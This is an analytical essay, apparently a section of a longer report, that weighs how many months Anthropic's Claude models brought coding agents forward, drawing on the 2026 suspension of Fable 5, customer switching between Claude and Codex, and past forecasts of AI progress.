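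Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a government letter that gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards and use it to look for security flaws in software. It argued that the flaws found in a demonstration of the method were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government published no competing account. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department never explained the order, even when lifting it.

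Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic restored it gradually and added a new filter against attempts to exploit the model, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. On 8 July (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*), Anthropic chose to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use instead.

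The withdrawal of Fable 5 took the best coding model away from everybody at once. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) put it ahead of OpenAI's best public model on every major benchmark. But the withdrawal is a weaker test of how much Anthropic mattered than it first appears, because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Most programmers had been using one of them a few days earlier and could go back to it without changing tools. Hardly anyone had had time to build a product around Fable 5.

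The usage data show no surge of users to OpenAI. Codex had passed 5 million weekly users by 2 June and passed 6 million on 12 July. At its spring growth rate, it would have had almost 9 million by then. Claude Code's estimated annualized revenue was over $14 billion in June and $14.3 billion on 6 July, so it stopped growing but didn't fall.

The bigger change came after Fable 5 had returned. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and its joint user count for Codex and ChatGPT Work rose from 6 million to 9 million in four days. Within hours of OpenAI announcing that the count had reached 7 million, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for Fable 5, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Anthropic's response is a stronger sign of easy switching than the user counts, because it had no need to give away computing power if it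 expected its customers to stay. OpenAI had inflated the counts by merging the Codex app into ChatGPT that same week.

Claude Code's estimated revenue then stayed between $14.3 and $14.5 billion until early August. The pause in access to Fable 5 may have contributed, but so may GPT-5.6, the new charges, or a shortage of programmers who hadn't yet tried an agent. TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew 20.8%. Codex was catching up, but these estimates can't show how many of Codex's new customers had left Claude.

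### Chinese-owned firms and the Pentagon

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that were more than half owned by firms from China and other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operated. This is in principle a better test than the loss of Fable 5, because it removed every Claude model, but people got around it. Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent accounts implies that some Chinese labs still had plenty of access months later. Companies that obeyed the rule could turn to OpenAI's models where these were available, or to Chinese models with open weights such as Kimi. The case is also weaker evidence because some of the Chinese models' quality may have come from Claude through distillation.

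The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk mainly affected military users and their contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, not over coding. The dispute continued through the spring, when Claude Code's estimated revenue grew more than fivefold, so any lost military business was small by comparison. We would need the contractors' records to know what they used instead and whether their programmers worked more slowly.

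### Customers who were free to leave

Voluntary switching is in some ways more informative than a ban, because customers leave when they think a substitute is good enough. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 41% to 39% among American businesses that pay their bills through Ramp, a provider of corporate cards. By August OpenAI was catching up, and companies were moving between the two as performance, prices and rules about data changed. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of businesses, and the figures cover all uses of AI, but Claude doesn't look irreplaceable in this market.

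The market was also growing more slowly by the autumn. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending in Ramp's data rose 1.65% from September to October, which would amount to about 22% over a year. When the market grows that slowly, a company that wants to grow quickly has to win customers from competitors.

Both editor companies built models to replace Claude. Cursor released Composer 15 months after making Claude its default, and Windsurf built SWE-1 to match a Claude model that was then 11 months old, so a replacement took roughly a year. By 2026 they could build on Chinese open-weight models, as Cursor did. But nobody lost access to Claude in Cursor, so we can't infer from Composer's existence that most users were happy to switch to it.

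By contrast, StackBlitz's Bolt still offered only Claude models in December 2025. When users asked for OpenAI's Codex or Gemini 3 Pro, Bolt (2025) replied that it tested every major model, found Claude better in real use, and would add a better model when one came along. StackBlitz had also been planning a second version of its own agent but decided to use Anthropic's ready-made agent software instead, according to Anthropic's customer story *StackBlitz は Claude を活用した AI Web 開発プラットフォームで 4 週間で ARR 400 万ドルを達成*. Its AI team was small, and Anthropic had many more people working on Claude Code. Using Anthropic's software saved StackBlitz work but presumably made it harder to switch to another company's models.

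Bolt's users switched tools more readily than Bolt switched models. Simons told Sacra that people who built side projects and personal apps left quickly and easily, which is why the company turned to business customers. Someone with a hobby project can try another tool in minutes, whereas a company changing models has to adapt its prompts and tools, as Cognition did for Sonnet 4.5.

### What customers could have switched to in 2024

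All of this switching happened in 2025 and 2026, when customers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 or a good open-weight model to switch to, so we can infer very little from it about 2024. The closest thing to a test from that year is StackBlitz's first attempt at Bolt, when the available substitutes weren't good enough.

Bolt gives a rough range for the delay. StackBlitz took about four months to go from its first look at Claude 3.5 Sonnet to launching Bolt. If GPT-4o was good enough, Bolt would have launched at about the same time without Claude. If StackBlitz had needed to wait for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the same four months would have put the launch in August 2025, ten months late. Early access to GPT-4.1, or another good model released before it, would have shortened that delay.

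Anthropic's example may have helped the substitutes of 2026. 虎嗅网 claims in its account of Codex's recovery that the market had already learned from Claude Code what a coding agent was when Codex CLI came out in April 2025. That seems exaggerated, because Claude Code had been in limited preview for only seven weeks, and Cursor and Devin were better known. The claim is more plausible for the millions who took up Codex in 2026, after Claude Code had been the leading agent for a year. A programmer who learned to hand over whole tasks by using Claude Code could take that habit to Codex in an afternoon. That programmer would lose very little if Claude then disappeared, but might have picked up the habit months later if Claude had never existed.

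## Forecasts and expert estimates of the speed-up

If Claude got programmers to use agents months sooner, agents may also have arrived earlier than AI forecasters expected. We can check this against the predictions many of them wrote down. A few people have also guessed directly how many months sooner advanced AI would arrive because of Anthropic.

### Forecasts and outcomes

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The group's own review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), reports that the actual best was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Overall, it found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected speed.

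The size of the miss depends on the starting point. The 72% was presumably the score of o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. From there, the record rose only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. The best model on sale in April 2025 scored about 64%, and from there the record rose halfway to the predicted 85%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports a smaller miss, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 82% at the end of September, a month late and three points short. Its figure is probably higher because it uses Anthropic's results for runs with extra computing power. But in the August thread on tdko's page, one of the scenario's authors agreed that progress was slower than *AI 2027* had described.

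A larger group made the same mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who made predictions around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for the top SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Their expectations were unusually high, since half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Agents could therefore have arrived later than this group expected but sooner than nearly everyone else did.

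The same people badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold that year, so it passed $16 billion roughly five months early, or about three and a half months early after correcting for an outdated starting figure in the survey. Anthropic's revenue doesn't explain the underestimate by itself, because OpenAI alone reached about $20 billion. The figures also cover every use of AI, not just coding.

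Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, was also too optimistic at first. At the start of 2025 he thought time horizons might reach eight hours by that summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two. In his August review he predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, which turned out to be too slow. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

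His biggest error was underestimating agents on software tasks whose results are easy to check. He had expected agents to handle such tasks at about four times the length that METR measured, and now thinks the factor is around 20. An agent can write its own tests for such a task and revise its code until they pass, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey of 421 people and now works at METR. In January 2026, she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest time horizon by the end of the year would be 24 hours. By 5 March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she thought this was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In its November update, METR estimated the best models' time horizon at about a working week. Her first forecast was therefore too low by less than a factor of two, and her revised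 one seems to have been too high.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Survey: combined revenue, end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Greenblatt: doubling time of time horizons | August 2025 | 170 days | About 110 days |
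| Cotra: longest time horizon, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |

Coding agents were not ahead of these forecasts in 2025, although people paid for AI sooner than the forecasters expected. Ability exceeded the forecasts only in the following winter. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Part of the increase from the group's earlier estimate came from dropping its old benchmark predictions from the calculation.

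Faster progress in 2026 also extended beyond coding. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten of Cotra's predictions, none about ordinary programming. She found that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead of her predictions, and several companies' systems got perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad.

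### Why the surprises are weak evidence about Anthropic

The surprise of that winter centered on a Claude model. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop, and two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls Claude Opus 4.5 the key breakthrough and describes tens of thousands of programmers announcing that agents were now really good. These reactions don't show that Anthropic made agents arrive early.

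The forecasters knew that Anthropic existed. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was for a world with Claude in it, so beating it shows only that progress was faster than she expected. To measure Anthropic's effect, we would need a forecast for a world without it, and nobody seems to have made one. Anthropic could have sped up agents by a year, and they would still have arrived on schedule if the forecasters had allowed for that.

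Other companies' models also beat expectations at about the same time. Greenblatt lists both OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and Opus 4.5 as significantly better than he had expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes its shorter forecasts partly to new results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, though one author also changed an important assumption because Opus 4.6 alone impressed him. Wiblin has found no better explanation for the jump than more data, more computing power and reinforcement learning on code, which he describes as the top priority at all the companies.

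A rough calculation shows how strong the coincidence is as evidence. Suppose there is a 25% chance that something particular to Anthropic caused the jump, and a 75% chance that every leading lab benefited from the same cause. Claude would be the first impressive model if Anthropic was responsible, and might still be first half the time if the cause was shared, because Anthropic was strong at coding. Seeing Claude first therefore raises the probability that Anthropic was responsible from 25% to 40%. But GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5, too soon for OpenAI to have trained it in response. If such a quick match is four times as likely when the cause is shared, the probability drops to 14%. These inputs are guesses, but the quick match will usually matter more than who came first.

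Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence that Anthropic sped up coding agents. Cotra's forecast started from a time horizon of about five hours in late November 2025 and reached 24 hours by the end of 2026, which meant doubling every 5.8 months. At that pace, models would have reached 12 hours in early July. Opus 4.6 did so in early February, five months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released later that month, reached 6.4 hours, a few weeks later than the same pace implied. Without Claude, Cotra would have had little reason in March to call her forecast too low.

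About half of those five months comes from her choice of a slow trend, since a four-month doubling time would have put a 12-hour model in late April. The measurement is also shaky. Just after Opus 4.6 nearly tripled its predecessor's result, GPT-5.3 scored below GPT-5.2, and a comment in tdko's thread attributes both results to noise. Even if the lead was real, it doesn't show what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

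### A guess of three to five months

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, in months, of how much Anthropic sped up coding agents. The existing guesses are about AI in general. The most detailed comes from a 2023 exchange in which neither side was arguing about coding agents, since these were still experiments and Anthropic did not yet sell a coding product.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a playbook for reducing the risks of AI. One of its ideas was a successful, careful AI lab. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company.) A commenter called simeon_c, who created the organization SaferAI, objected that such a lab makes the AI race worse. He guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic had shortened AI timelines by three to five months and had led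 to two significant product features that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

He argued that very few companies were near the frontier. Google hadn't been a serious competitor for months, he said, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have relaxed for longer after ChatGPT and again after GPT-4. Most of the three to five months came from his belief that OpenAI had released both products earlier because of Anthropic. He also distrusted the general argument that somebody else would have done the same thing, because it requires more knowledge of the alternative than we have.

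Karnofsky accepted that one more competitor adds pressure, but thought the effect would be small in a field with many players. He also thought it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product earlier would bring forward transformative AI by the same amount. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If OpenAI had held back ChatGPT, its researchers would have kept working, and the leading labs already had enough money to go at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out.

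simeon_c replied that three to five months was, if anything, a lower bound. An earlier product brings investment, demand for chips and new talent earlier, and AI then helps to build better AI. Karnofsky didn't see how this could add up to more than the original head start. If all of these things would have happened anyway, and each now happens three months sooner, the final result should also come about three months sooner.

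Later reporting supports part of each position. If the Reuters account of ChatGPT's hurried launch is right, ChatGPT came out three and a half months early, which is close to simeon_c's figure. But GPT-4 still came out in March 2023, so Anthropic seems to have sped up the release of ChatGPT and not the stronger model. Karnofsky made this same distinction between the product and the model.

People made similar guesses about Claude 3 in 2024. One forum commenter expected it to bring OpenAI's next generation of models forward by about three months. *Was releasing Claude-3 net-negative?* argues that the time would have to come out of safety testing or product development, because a company that wants to beat a rival's model can't skimp on training. We can't check the three-month guess, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when it had planned to release those models.

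### The same arguments applied to coding agents

Karnofsky's point about a crowded field applies better to coding agents than it did to chatbots in 2023. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had announced o3, Google had announced Jules, and several startups had agents. *AI 2027* depicted the leading company three to nine months ahead of the others, but the AI Futures Project now puts the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. However, a missing competitor would have mattered most in the summer and autumn of 2024, when the field was less crowded and the makers of Cursor and Bolt were choosing a model.

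His distinction between products and capability also applies to coding agents. OpenAI's seven-week sprint changed a product's release date, and the model, o3, already existed. But people use coding agents to build AI, which they hardly did with the first version of ChatGPT, so releasing an agent early could also bring the next model forward.

We can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose programmers get a good agent $m$ months sooner, and an agent makes AI research progress faster by a fraction $u$. During those $m$ months, researchers get through an extra $um$ months' worth of work. After that, both worlds have the agent and move at the same speed, so the world with the early agent reaches every later milestone sooner by

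$$\frac{u\,m}{1+u}$$

months. This is always less than $m$, which agrees with Karnofsky.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive by the spring of 2026. Research also needs computing power, so Todd thinks overall progress was only about 1.2 times as fast. At that speed ($u = 0.2$), getting an agent five months early brings later milestones forward by 25 days. If agents double the speed of research, as they may have done inside Anthropic by October 2026, those milestones come two and a half months earlier.

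The first good agents probably did almost nothing to speed up the next models. METR ran a randomized trial of early-2025 tools with experienced open-source developers, who took longer when they could use AI. The five months that programmers might have waited without Claude ended in April 2025, so they fall in the period when the tools helped least. AI research inside a lab differs from open-source maintenance, but the trial gives no reason to think the early start made the next models arrive sooner.

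An early start could also compound through investment. Todd reports that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026, with Anthropic responsible for most of the increase. More revenue lets companies buy more chips, which they use to make better models. If Anthropic brought that money into the industry sooner, the whole field could have gained, including its rivals' suppliers.

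But more money can't quickly increase the supply of chips. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, when it would normally have fallen. At least in the short run, much of the extra money from coding agents went into higher prices. Over several years it could still lead to more factories, so this effect of an early start may be small at first and grow later.

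Karnofsky suggested that investment might depend on how long ago the first exciting product came out, in which case an early launch brings everything forward, or on how good the models are, in which case the launch date hardly matters. He expected the truth to lie in between. Claude Code's revenue fits the second possibility somewhat better. It rose from about $500 million a year in early September 2025 to $2.5 billion in February 2026, doubling roughly every 2.2 months. After the stronger models of that winter, it doubled about every 1.6 months, despite starting from a much larger base. With better models available, late starters could also grow very quickly, as Codex did in 2026.

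Some leads also disappear because a company did something early that everyone was going to do. Anthropic made about six months of progress in two months with its Mythos Preview model, as measured on its own capability index. Todd thinks a chance result or an unusually large increase in training compute is a more plausible explanation than a lasting acceleration. A company can make such a large increase once, but it can't keep increasing its spending at the same rate, and rivals catch up when they do their own large training runs.

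An early start would bring later advances forward by more than its original length only if it permanently changed how fast the field moves. Another strong competitor might change that pace by putting continual pressure on the others. But that effect would come from Anthropic continuing to compete, and it would exist even if Claude had never been first at anything.

### Whether somebody else would have done it anyway

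Anthropic's leaders have long argued that powerful AI would come with or without them. Before they left OpenAI, Dario Amodei and his colleagues expected that if they didn't scale up language models, another company soon would. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said its competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. On this view, removing Anthropic might even speed up its rivals.

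These statements come from interested parties. People who worry about AI and build it have a strong motive to believe that their work changes little. Anthropic's marketing has the opposite bias, since the company gains when customers think no other model is good enough. We should probably discount both.

A critical essay from 2025 describes Anthropic's founders as having acted like "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. Much of its case is about OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, and published the scaling laws that showed competitors how to do the same. The essay guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and gives Amodei's circle much of the credit.

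If this is right, the founders may have sped up AI a great deal, but mostly before Anthropic existed. They had already trained GPT-3 when they left OpenAI. GPT-3 and the scaling laws would exist without Anthropic, so that work doesn't count towards the company's effect on coding agents. The essay also accuses the founders of speeding up AI by starting a competitor, but it doesn't separate out how many months of the speed-up came from that. It acknowledges that it isn't a balanced analysis.

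The essay does contain good evidence that somebody else doesn't always step in, because a rival can have the technology, the money and the right people for years without acting. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, it recounts that Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but didn't commit to scaling it up. After GPT-3 came out, the head of Google's research division argued for one giant model, but his superiors refused until ChatGPT frightened them. OpenAI did something similar with coding when it broke up its first Codex team.

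The parallel with coding agents is imperfect, because the doubters at Google had never seen a language model succeed as a mass product. By 2024, every large lab had seen Copilot sell, and several startups were already asking for better models for their agents. A company could still have underestimated the market for coding agents, but that mistake would have been harder to make.

In a 2026 defense of Anthropic, one writer argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would realistically have led the frontier without the company, whereas critics often compare the real world with one where nothing takes its place. He is mainly interested in safety, accepts that Anthropic accelerated AI, and is unsure whether the company has been good for the world overall. Having two other strong labs makes a delay of many years in the arrival of coding agents very unlikely, but it doesn't make the delay negligible.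 In the racing model, losing one of three equally fast labs delays arrival by two months, and by more if the other two are waiting for the same approach to work.
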